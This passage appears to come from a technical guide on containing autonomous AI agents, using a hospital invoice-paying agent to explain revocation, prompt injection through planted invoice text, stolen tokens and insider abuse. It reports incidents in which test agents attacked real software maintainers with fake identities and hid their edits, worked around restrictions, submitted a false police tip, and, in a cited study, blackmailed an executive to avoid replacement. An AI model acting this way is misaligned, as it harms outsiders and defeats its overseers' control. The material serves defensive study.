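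Stopping all 50 agents is more disruptive because it delays 100 payments an hour. An attacker might try to cause this by sending the hospital 50 invoices, each containing an instruction for an agent to open a payroll record. A person should therefore decide whether to stop the whole group, though the payment system can hold all unsent payments in the meantime.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has outlined a way to estimate the risk of a defensive action, so that organisations can automate the safest ones first. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, these are often actions that advise a person without changing a system directly. The NCSC's Dave Chismon adds that researchers still need ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are safe to treat as such. OpenAI is aiming for more automation. It overhauled its response system after its agents escaped their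 controls and compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes its goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

A response in July 2026 shows how much people can do quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing a model when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They declared an incident and stopped all related evaluations, not only the run that had triggered the alert. Stopping them all was sensible, because researchers identified 19 actions, across 10 runs, that involved real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

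### The UK advice on pulling the plug

The NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, and formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" on an agent at once if anyone detects or reports an incident. The NCSC warns that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and it also wants controls that quickly restrict network access and cut communication between the agent and the model.

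The hospital needs all three switches because they stop different things. Cutting off the model stops agent 17 from choosing new actions, but its harness may still carry out a tool call the model has already requested. Disconnecting the machine stops that call too, but not a sub-agent on another machine or a thief using a copied key. Revocation stops both, provided news of it reaches the services they contact.

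Turner also reports that the NCSC suggests organisations first run agents during office hours, when more people can intervene, and extend to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to act alone. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, argues that "someone has to be able to stop it immediately, without a meeting".

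### Four ways to withdraw a credential

The simplest method is to give tokens a short lifetime and refuse to renew them. Agent 17's token currently lasts until 18:00, so this method would need a much shorter lifetime, perhaps 15 minutes.

The issuer can instead publish a signed list of revoked serial numbers, which each service downloads at intervals. Certificate authorities have long done this for website certificates. In the third method, the service checks the token with the issuer on every request, so it always has current information.

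The fourth method is for the issuer to notify services as soon as it revokes something. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework is a standard for such notices. The sender, called the transmitter, signs each message, and each receiver either accepts messages as they arrive or collects them at intervals. Both forms of delivery include acknowledgement, according to slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM, so the issuer can tell which services have not yet received a notice.

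A companion standard specifies what the notices mean. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define events for "human or robotic users", so the profile can cover agents. Four of them suit the hospital:

- "Session revoked" tells services to stop accepting agent 17's current session.
- "Token claims change" gives new values for fields in a token, which could narrow the agent's rights.
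- "Credential change" reports that someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential.
- "Risk level change" reports a new rating of low, medium or high.

Here is a notice that revokes agent 17's token two minutes after the payroll request:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.hospital.example",
  "aud": "https://payables.hospital.example",
  "jti": "notice-20261207-04",
  "iat": 1796657590,
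  "sub_id": {
    "format": "jwt_id",
    "iss": "https://issuer.hospital.example",
    "jti": "agent17-20261207-01"
  },
  "events": {
    "<session-revoked event type>": {
      "event_timestamp": 1796657587,
      "initiating_entity": "policy",
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Signed request for payroll data" }
    }
  }
}
```

The "sub_id" field contains the serial number of the revoked token. The event's timestamp records when the token was revoked, and "iat" records when the issuer created the notice, here three seconds later.

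A notice does not block anything by itself. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group*, the receiver takes whatever measures it considers appropriate, so the hospital has to configure each service to refuse the token. Some products may also not support narrowing. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, but its use cases do not include "token claims change". A product could therefore meet the profile and still ignore a notice that removes agent 17's right to pay.

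### How many requests get through

*VERA*, a 2026 proposal for revoking delegated authority, includes a formula for the requests that services may accept on out-of-date authority. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, multiply the request rate by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delay in delivering the revocation. The hospital should also count the time before anyone decides to revoke:

requests = rate × (time to the decision + time for the withdrawal to take effect)

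Agent 17 makes 2,000 requests an hour, or about 33 a minute. If the alert takes 2 minutes and services then wait for a 15-minute token to expire, about 567 requests can pass in those 17 minutes. If a pushed notice instead takes effect 30 seconds after the alert, about 83 requests can pass in 2.5 minutes.

| Method | Requests that can pass | Daily load | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
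| Token lasting until 18:00, with no revocation | About 15,000 | 50 tokens | Agents keep working all day |
| 15-minute tokens | Up to 567 | 2,000 tokens | All agents stop within 15 minutes |
| List downloaded every 5 minutes | Up to 233 | 120 downloads per service | Services rely on an old list or refuse requests |
| Query on every request | About 67 | 1,000,000 queries | Services refuse requests or accept them unchecked |
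| Pushed notice | About 83 | One notice per service for each revocation | New revocations do not arrive |

The figure for 15-minute tokens assumes that the issuer renewed the token just before the decision. On average, half the lifetime would remain, and about 317 requests would pass. An attacker sending requests at the rate limit of 4,000 an hour could get twice as many through in most of these cases.

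Faster delivery does little to protect the hospital's money, because an agent making 33 requests a minute can spend its whole daily budget in about 15 seconds. The daily limit caps payments at $40,000 whether the hospital relies on a 15-minute token or a pushed notice. The notice does more to protect information, since the agent could read far fewer supplier records in the shorter window.

Once notices arrive within 30 seconds, the time taken to decide on suspension matters most. In the alert test described earlier, the monitor phoned after 12 seconds, but nobody opened the alert for 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Suspending the agent automatically at the time of the call would let about 23 requests through, compared with 139 if the hospital waited for someone to open the alert.

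For payments, the hospital can remove the delivery delay. The database command that reserves money from the daily budget can also require `suspended = false` in the same row. Once someone suspends agent 17, no later payment can reserve money, even if its token is still valid.

### When the issuer is unreachable

If a service has to ask the issuer every time, payments stop whenever the issuer fails. This is a bigger problem than the query load, since one server can handle a million queries a day. Kroehl's draft envelope format requires the service to reject an envelope if it includes an address for checking revocation and the service cannot get an answer from that address. An organisation may make an exception for low-risk actions, but only through an explicit policy that it can audit.

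If the issuer pushes revocation notices, the payment system cannot tell a broken connection from a day without revocations, because it receives nothing in either case. The issuer could send a test notice every minute, and the payment system could stop accepting payments after five minutes without one.

The hospital could combine pushed notices with 15-minute tokens. If a notice gets lost, the token still expires, provided the issuer has stopped renewing it. Staff also need a way to suspend an agent directly at the payment system, because an attacker might disable the issuer just before using a stolen key.

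### Agents with authority from more than one source

Revoking agent 17's token should also stop the sub-agent that agent 17 started at 10:20 to look for duplicate invoices. If the sub-agent presents a signed chain, the service can find agent 17's revoked credential in it and refuse the request. A token obtained through token exchange has its own serial number, so the issuer must record which token it came from and revoke both.

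Authority is harder to withdraw from an agent that several others share. If agents 17 and 31 both delegate to one duplicate-checking agent and the hospital withdraws only agent 17's delegation, the duplicate checker still has valid authority from agent 31.

In *VERA*, each delegation is an arrow in a graph that begins at trusted starting points, called roots. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unrevoked path leads to it from a root. If G is the graph and e is the withdrawn delegation, the agents that lose authority are

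T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that some path reaches, and the backslash means "except for". The formula gives the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. If agent 17's delegation to the duplicate checker is withdrawn, no agent loses its authority, because agent 31 also delegated to the duplicate checker. Without agent 31's delegation, both the duplicate checker and the scanning agent would lose their authority.

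Two simpler rules get such cases wrong. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop the duplicate checker while agent 31 still needed it. Revoking only agents inside the hospital would leave the scanning agent running when it should stop. Liu and colleagues compared the rules on 1,960 withdrawals in workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for multi-agent systems. The first rule gave the right result in 35.7% of cases and the second in 49.0%. In 320 cases where a shared agent had another source of authority, *VERA* always kept the agent running and the first rule always stopped it. However, the 500 test runs repeated only 25 set-ups, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often these errors occur in real organisations.

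When staff withdraw several delegations at once, the software needs to calculate their combined effect. The duplicate checker holds delegations from agents 17 and 31. Withdrawing either one alone removes no agent's authority, but withdrawing both removes the checker's. Software that calculated each effect separately and added the results would leave the checker running. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets of withdrawals. The error is most likely to matter during an incident, when staff may revoke many delegations together.

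The calculation takes about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Checking the signed evidence takes almost half a second, but a service does this once per revocation, not on every request. The rule assumes that any one source of authority is enough. If the hospital required approval from both agents, losing either would have to stop the duplicate checker. *VERA* also leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems.

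The duplicate checker may be unsafe even with valid authority from agent 31. If a planted instruction hijacked agent 17, agent 17 may have passed it on to the checker. The hospital should then suspend the checker until staff have examined what it received.

### What revocation cannot undo

Zhou and Zhang argue that the effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed. At 10:33, agent 17's work might be in four different states:

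| State | What revocation does | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has copied supplier records | Blocks further reading | Find the copies and restrict their use |
| A payment is waiting for the 16:00 batch | Nothing, unless the payment system checks again | Hold or cancel the payment |
| The bank has received a payment order | Nothing | Ask the bank to cancel or return it |
| A payment has timed out | Blocks an authorised retry | Find out from the bank whether it paid |

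If the agent has already emailed the supplier records to someone outside, no access control can recall them.

Queued work is easy to overlook when stopping an agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's work creates a queue message and a reservation at another service. A controller cancels the task, revokes the original token and confirms that the agent's process has ended, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the operation. MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, both treat cancellation as a request to stop, so a successful reply does not prove that the work has stopped.

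Their solution is to number each period of authority. Suppose every job from agent 17 carries the number 41. When the hospital withdraws the agent's authority, the issuer raises the number to 42 and stops granting anything under 41. Each service then installs a fence, a rule that refuses any job numbered 41 at the moment it would take effect. The hospital can therefore block a job without finding the queue that contains it. Services also report what they accepted before their fences went up, and the reports have to account for every message passed between them. Otherwise, two services could both report empty queues and miss a job passing between them.

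The numbers also determine which unfinished jobs a shared agent may continue. The duplicate checker may continue its work for agent 31, but it must stop any job it started for agent 17 unless the system explicitly transfers that job to authority that does not depend on agent 17.

Zhu and Wang tested this on a small simulated system. An already scheduled operation still went through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that raised the number without installing fences. It was refused in all four runs that tested fences, including one with a restart and one with an out-of-date process. The tests involved no real outside services. The method also cannot confirm that work has ended at a service that offers no status query, fence, expiry or final receipt, and some of the hospital's suppliers and banks may offer none of these.

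### A revocation drill

Staff run the drill in the copy of the payment system, with a person on duty who doesn't know when it will start:

1. Have agent 17's harness read invoices at its usual pace and start a sub-agent. Leave one test payment in the queue for the 16:00 batch, and have a simulated bank give no reply to another.
2. Send the planted payroll request and start the clock. The person on duty follows the written procedure.
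3. From a second machine, keep sending requests with copies of the agent's test key and token. If the requests came only from agent 17's machine, disconnecting it would hide a failed revocation.
4. Try to renew the old token, and have the sub-agent request another invoice.
5. Release the 16:00 batch and confirm that the held payment stays put.
6. Reinstate the agent, and confirm that its old key and token still fail.

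A run with pushed notices might produce these figures:

| Number to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Time from the planted request to the decision to suspend | 2 minutes |
| Time from the decision to the last accepted request, for each service | 30 seconds for invoices, 0 for payments |
| Requests accepted after the planted one | 83 |
| Money paid after the decision | $0 |
| Sub-agents still able to act after 5 minutes | 0 |
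| Unrelated agents stopped | 0 |
| Operations with an unknown outcome, and time to settle them | 1, settled in 18 minutes |
| Time from suspension to reinstatement | 3 hours |

Zhu and Wang distinguish three results that the hospital can use to grade the drill. The agent's authority is "quiescent" if the evidence accounts for all earlier work and shows that it can have no further effect. It is "not quiescent" if something can still act, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. In the example, the result stays indeterminate for 18 minutes, until the bank reports what happened to the unanswered payment. Staff must not record a success just because a waiting period has ended.

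They should then repeat the drill with one service disconnected when the notice goes out. That service must refuse the old token as soon as it reconnects. They should also repeat the drill with the issuer switched off, and the person on duty must still be able to stop agent 17's payments from the payment system itself.

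## How the scheme holds up when the agent is compromised

If a planted instruction takes over agent 17, the agent still signs requests with its own key and its software still matches the approved hash, so the payment system keeps accepting any request that fits the envelope. Much the same happens if a thief copies the key, or if the model starts to carry out its task in a way nobody intended. The limits still hold, but the hospital can no longer assume that a permitted request is one it wanted.

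### A deputy that text can persuade

Norman Hardy described the original confused deputy in 1988. A company rented out time on a shared computer, where customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing file. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write to that file, even though the customer did not.

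The operating system had checked the compiler's permission, although the file name came from the customer. Capabilities fix this by combining a file's name with the right to use it. The customer has to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and can only pass one they already have. The compiler uses its own capability only for the statistics.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also describe their procurement-agent scenario as a confused deputy. The attacker who took over a minor tool sends crafted requests that get the agent to carry out actions the attacker could not perform directly. Other agents have come to trust the procurement agent's output, so they do not question its approvals. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to company devices. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks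 it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Capabilities would largely solve the case of the update agent. Its own capability would cover only installing approved patches, so anyone who wanted the logs deleted would have to supply the right to delete them. Capabilities would also help with the procurement agent, because a minor tool with its own narrow capability would not inherit the agent's rights.

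The invoice agent is harder to protect. A supplier's invoice contains text but grants no rights, so agent 17 must use its own right to schedule payments. Fixed code in Hardy's compiler determined which right served which purpose, but in an agent the model makes that choice, and the text it reads can change the result. Capabilities keep agent 17 from using rights it doesn't have, but someone can still use text to make it misuse the rights it has.

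Zhou and Zhang separate information that may inform a decision from the authority to make it. An agent can get facts from a retrieved document and evidence of the right recipient from a trusted directory, but reading either one does not in itself authorise any action. ToolFence, one of the systems they survey, applies part of this idea by checking where sensitive argument values come from.

The hospital could go further and take the choice of payee and amount away from the model. Ordinary code would create a capability for each invoice, with the payee taken from the supplier records and the maximum amount from the hospital's purchase order. The model could then decide only whether to use that capability. A persuasive sentence in an invoice could delay a payment or trigger one that the hospital had already agreed to, but it could not redirect the money. This works for invoices because the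 hospital knows in advance what it ordered. An assistant that has to act on whatever arrives by email has no similar record from which to set the limits.

### A fraudulent supplier already on file

Suppose a cleaning firm passed the hospital's checks two years ago, and its owner now bills for work that nobody did. The invoices may contain planted instructions for the agent to pay at once, or they may contain no instructions. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not catch a false invoice that contains no instructions.

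The scheme still guarantees that the money goes to a supplier on file, that no payment exceeds $5,000 and that agent 17 schedules no more than $40,000 a day. The log records which agent paid which invoice under which version of the envelope, which helps the hospital recover the money. But a false invoice for $4,900 every week costs the hospital $254,800 a year without exceeding either limit.

Accountants have long used a three-way match against this kind of fraud: they compare the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and pay only if all three agree. Software can do the comparison, but it protects against fraud only if the three records come from independent sources. If agent 17 could edit purchase orders, a planted instruction could make it write an order to fit the invoice. Its envelope must therefore exclude creating or editing purchase orders and delivery records. Cleaning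 involves no delivery, so a ward manager has to confirm the work, and an accomplice on the ward could defeat the check.

A limit for each supplier catches some of what remains. If the cleaning firm's genuine invoices come to about $12,000 a month, the hospital could hold any invoice that takes the monthly total above $15,000 until a person reviews it. One extra invoice for $4,900 would bring the total to $16,900 and be held. The owner could still add up to $3,000 a month unnoticed, or $36,000 a year, and would probably work out the threshold after a few attempts.

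Staff can also examine payments at random. Checking 2% of the hospital's 1,000 daily payments means 20 cases, or 100 minutes of work at five minutes each. The chance that they pick at least one of n false invoices is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

With one false invoice a week, that is about 18% after ten weeks and 65% after a year. The checker has to phone the ward or look at the order, because a well-made false invoice would still look correct when reread.

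Permitted actions can leak information as well as lose money. Agent 17 reads supplier records and is allowed to fill in the payment reference, which the payee sees. A planted instruction could make it put one supplier's details in the reference on a payment to another. The payment system can prevent this by generating the reference from the invoice number instead of letting the agent write it.

### Stolen tokens

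In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from many companies' accounts on Salesforce, which stores customer and sales records. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat tool from Salesloft that the companies had connected to those accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), by Google's security researchers, reports that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers exported large amounts of data from 8 August until at least 18 August, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys to other systems. They deleted the export jobs to hide their work, but the logs survived. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token.

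The attackers did not have to break into Salesforce or any customer's network, because the tokens were valid. Proof of possession would have made the tokens useless without the matching private keys. But the attackers had reached the systems where the vendor stored the tokens, and they would have taken any private keys stored there too. The protection therefore depends on keeping the keys in hardware that never releases them.

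A narrower envelope would have reduced the damage even though the attackers had working tokens. A chat tool that records sales enquiries has little need to export whole tables, and an hourly limit on records would have slowed or stopped the theft. Shorter token lifetimes would also have helped. Drift's attackers had at least ten days, whereas a thief who copies agent 17's token and private key can use them only until 18:00, and cannot renew them from another machine if the issuer requires fresh attestation. Decoy cloud keys among the stored records might also have raised an alarm, since the attackers were looking for cloud keys.

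Many organisations would struggle to limit a theft like this. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If the hospital's 50 agents shared one key, staff would have to stop all of them to shut out the thief.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose the hospital introduces another agent that reads registration forms and adds new suppliers to the file. The new agent cannot pay anyone, and agent 17 still cannot add suppliers. A fraudster submits a registration form and, a week later, an invoice. The new agent adds the fraudster's firm to the file, agent 17 pays it, and the enforcement point permits both actions. The restriction to suppliers "on file" no longer protects the hospital, although nobody changed agent 17's envelope.

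Accountants prevent this among people by separating duties, so that whoever adds a supplier cannot also pay it. A fraud then needs two people to cooperate. The separation is weaker between two agents that run on the same model, because text that misleads one may well mislead the other. The hospital should have a person approve each new supplier, or hold the first payment to each one, as it already does after a change of bank details.

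Staff can look for such combinations before they deploy a new agent. For each group of agents that can pass information to one another, they combine the permissions and check that

F ⊄ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ

where A₁ to Aₙ are the permissions of the n agents and F is a forbidden combination, such as adding a supplier and paying one. If the group holds all of F, at least one of the actions needs a person's approval. The check covers only combinations that someone thought to list.

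While the agents are running, the checker needs a shared record of what they have done. Bounded Agents, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, tracks the session's history, scope and budgets, and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that the system admits actions one at a time. If two servers approved the two halves of a forbidden combination at the same time, neither would find the other half in the history. The shared budget had the same problem until the payment system reserved money in one indivisible step.

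It can be hard to tell which agents can pass information to one another. In the July 2026 incident from the previous section, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had set up the agents under test as independent. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In the hospital, a comment field in the supplier records could become a similar channel, because all 50 agents read those records. Agent 17 can't write there because its access is read-only, and the hospital should check that this is true of every agent that shares the file.

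Agents can also harm one another without an attacker setting off the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a planning fault that makes several agents pass the same unclear task back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results that others accept as true, and one picks a malicious tool that spreads further instructions. The hospital's rate limit of 4,000 requests an hour would stop the flood of requests early, but agent 17 could still accept a false report, so payments need their own checks against the hospital's records.

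### The attack nobody ordered

The agents in AISI's test had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a common challenge in security training. No outsider steered them. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

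Agents acted against outsiders in 10 runs, nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent researched the maintainers of a public software project and proposed a malicious change to its code. It then created several fake identities to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

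The agents never broke out of their sandbox. No one had written an envelope for them, but most of what they did would have counted as misuse inside it, because AISI had permitted internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still overstepped. The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before general network monitoring detected the traffic through Tor. AISI had no real-time monitor of the agents' actions.

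AISI's later experiments suggest that clearer instructions would not have been enough to prevent the attacks. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers restarted the model from a summary of its earlier actions, which they had edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked as often as before. It sometimes agreed that the attack would be harmful but went ahead anyway, and sometimes wrongly concluded that the target was simulated.

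The choice of model made a large difference. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of cases and three other models did so in 0–13%. These figures come from one moment in one task, so they don't show how often any of these models oversteps in general. An organisation also can't count on keeping the safer model, because the provider may replace it.

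AISI has since tightened its network controls and is adding monitors that can block actions during a test. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that the cyber safeguards on its generally released models were disabled in the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has built for its own tests. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It therefore serves as an enforcement point, a monitor and a suspension switch, although a learned classifier will raise some false alarms where a fixed network rule would not.

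### A false tip that took 72 days to find

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which groups further cases into four kinds. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September.

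The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes some of these incidents in more detail. Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university-hosted scientific tool, found a weakness in a script and used it to run commands on the university's server. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step.

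In another run, Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a tip with invented information to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site's filter marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay unacceptable. They had not known about the tip until then, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports.

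Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. Judging by the published descriptions, ordinary controls could have stopped or flagged the acts in both incidents:

| Act | Control that could have stopped it | Control that could have flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Creating fake accounts and proposing malicious code | A network that refuses unlisted destinations | An alert on any new outside account |
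| Sending messages and files to strangers | A hold on outgoing messages | A same-day review of outgoing messages |
| Using Tor | The same network rule | Traffic monitoring, which did flag it |
| Leaving accounts for other agents | The same network rule | A comparison of logs across agents |
| Running commands on the university's server | A gateway that accepts only expected values in each argument | An alert on refused arguments |
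| Submitting forms | Permission to read pages, with a hold on submissions | A daily list of submitted forms |
| Using access tokens to reach restricted data | A broker that attaches only the agent's own credentials and removes others | An alert on unfamiliar credentials |
| Using shortened links | A gateway that finds the final address before it decides | An alert when a link leads to a blocked address |

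The last control resembles ZTAC, which, according to Zhou and Zhang, identifies the real target before authorising an operation and checks again at the moment of use. The simplest item in the table is a daily list of submitted forms, which might have reduced the 72 days to one.

Some of these controls severely limit what an agent can do. AISI's agents needed the internet for their tools, and an agent whose job is to browse the web cannot work from a short list of approved sites. The controls are easier for the hospital to apply, because agent 17 never needs to open a web page or send a message to a stranger. The hospital's network can block every connection except those to the issuer, the model provider and the accounts-payable systems.

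The Tribune reports that Anthropic's new detection and blocking tools blocked all the reported cases when the company tested them. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the test is little evidence of how the tools would handle actions that nobody has seen yet. The company also restricted live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can show that the safeguards are reliable.

In both incidents, much of the protection came from outsiders' defences. A maintainer refused the code, and a spam filter caught the tip. The hospital's enforcement points protect its payments and records, but the police department had none that could check what Anthropic had authorised its agent to do. An organisation that gives an agent internet access therefore has to control what leaves its network as carefully as what reaches its own systems.

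### Giving the agent another way out

Companies have long had to deal with employees who come under pressure to misuse their legitimate access. In October 2025, Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, applied measures developed for this problem to AI agents. The experiment reused a scenario from earlier Anthropic research, in which an agent with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and finds evidence that the executive is having an affair. The agent can use this evidence for blackmail.

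Across ten models and 66,600 runs, the agents attempted blackmail in 38.73% of cases without any countermeasure. The rate fell to 1.21% when Gomez gave them an escalation channel outside the executive's control that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, and to 0.85% when they also received emails about the company's compliance rules.

An escalation channel changes what the agent can do when it is stuck, whereas AISI's edited summary only told the model more about its target. This difference may explain why the channel helped and the summary did not, though the models and tasks were too different for a firm comparison. A channel might also have helped in the AISI runs where the agent believed no permitted solution existed, because the agent could have reported the problem and stopped.

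The agent has to choose to use the channel, so the channel cannot replace an enforcement point. The study also tested one artificial scenario with unusually stark options. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, used the affair as leverage even when nothing threatened them and their goals did not conflict with the company's.

For agent 17, the hospital could add a tool that reports a problem to the accounts team, sets the invoice aside and lets the agent move on. The agent would then not have to guess an amount when a scan is unreadable. However, staff would have to answer these reports. If each of the 50 agents escalated ten invoices a day, at five minutes each, this would take almost 42 hours of staff time a day. Staff should also treat the agent's explanation as untrusted text, because a hijacked agent could use it to argue for a false payment.

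### Failures against controls

Each cell gives the most that a control can do if the hospital has set it up correctly:

| Failure | Envelope checked on every request | Proof of possession | Attestation | Shared history and budgets | Human approval | Alerts and revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Limits it to the agent's rights | No help | Catches an altered tool | Cap the total loss | Stops the actions it covers | Flag refused requests |
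| Fraudulent supplier on file | Caps each payment | No help | No help | Cap the total and block repeats | Stops it if staff check independent records | Rarely help in time |
| Copied token | Limits the thief | Stops it | No help | Cap the total loss | Stops the actions it covers | Flag failed signatures |
| Copied token and private key | Limits the thief | No help | Blocks renewal from another machine | Cap the total loss | Stops the actions it covers | End the theft once someone notices |
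| Harm from permitted steps | Little help | Shows which agent took each step | No help | Stop listed combinations | Puts a person between the steps | Flag known sequences |
| Agent that oversteps by itself | Stops whatever lies outside it | No help | No help | Cap the total loss | Stops the actions it covers | Flag refused requests and stop the agent |

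## How the scheme holds up against insiders

The controls that contain a hijacked agent depend on the people who run them. Suppose an administrator changes agent 17's payment limit in the issuer's register from $5,000 to $50,000. At 07:30 the issuer reads the register as usual and signs a credential with the higher limit. The signature is genuine and the agent's key matches, so the payment system accepts a $38,000 payment.

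The signature does not show that anyone entitled to grant those rights decided to grant them. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its own design, which requires a named person to sign each decision to restart a halted agent. The signature on a malicious decision will still verify. It helps investigators afterwards because the signer cannot easily deny the decision, but if someone stole the key, the record names the wrong person.

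### Who counts as an insider

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting, or intending to exploit, legitimate access in ways that could cause harm. They argue that the definition applies equally to any "entity", so it also covers an agent that oversteps by itself.

From known cases, they draw five main dimensions on which human insiders differ:

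- **Intent.** Some insiders act deliberately and others unwittingly.
- **Outside influence.** An insider may act alone, or an outsider may direct, manipulate or coerce them.
- **Covertness.** Some insiders hide their actions, so organisations tend to underestimate how many they have.
- **Timing.** Most known insiders turned harmful after they joined, which means that checks at hiring would have missed them.
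- **Access.** Insiders often gain more access than their role requires, partly because employers forget to cancel old rights when people change jobs.

Martin and Mercer warn that access controls are never foolproof, because a determined insider can usually get around them. They also call the evidence on insider risk flimsy. The hospital can work out what each person could do alone, even though it can't predict who will turn against it.

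### Five positions of power

| Position | What one person could do alone | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of envelopes | Raise a limit, or add themselves as an approver | Anyone who compares the new version with the old one |
| Holder of the issuer's signing key | Create valid credentials for agents that do not exist | Anyone who compares credentials in use with the register |
| Administrator of the register or enforcement point | Register a false agent, or let requests through unchecked | Anyone who compares payments with approvals |
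| Reader of alerts | Dismiss a real alert, or mute the rule behind it | A second recipient |
| Ordinary user | Get an agent to do what the user may not | The service, if it also checks the user's rights |

A dishonest envelope writer could add their own public key to the envelope's list of people who may override refusals, then approve any blocked request. They might leave the $5,000 limit alone, since people watch that number. Reviewers should therefore check the names in an envelope as carefully as the amounts.

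The administrator of the enforcement point can bypass the limits without changing the envelope. If they stop the payment system from comparing requests with the limits, every credential still looks correct.

### Borrowing an agent's rights

An ordinary user can misuse an agent without holding a special position. In the patch-agent scenario described earlier, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider outside the privileged IT group gets an update agent to delete firewall logs while it installs a patch. The insider hides the harmful instruction in a request for routine work, and the deletion removes records that investigators might need to trace the insider's other activity.

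A service can prevent this by allowing only what both the agent and the person behind the request may do:

R = R_agent ∩ R_user

Here R_agent is the set of actions the agent may take, R_user is the set the user may take, and R is the set the service allows for this request. The insider has no right to delete firewall logs, so the agent cannot delete them on the insider's behalf. Installing patches needs a separate rule if ordinary staff may request patches but not install them.

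The harness has to take the user's identity from the login, because a user could type "I am in the IT group" into the prompt. The rule doesn't help against a member of the IT group who is allowed to delete logs. The agencies' advice to hold log deletions for human approval covers that case, provided the person who asked for the deletion cannot also approve it.

Agent 17 usually works without a user. But if the hospital added a chat window, a ward clerk could ask the agent for suppliers' bank details, so the records system would need to check the clerk's rights as well as the agent's.

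### A stolen key that opened government mailboxes

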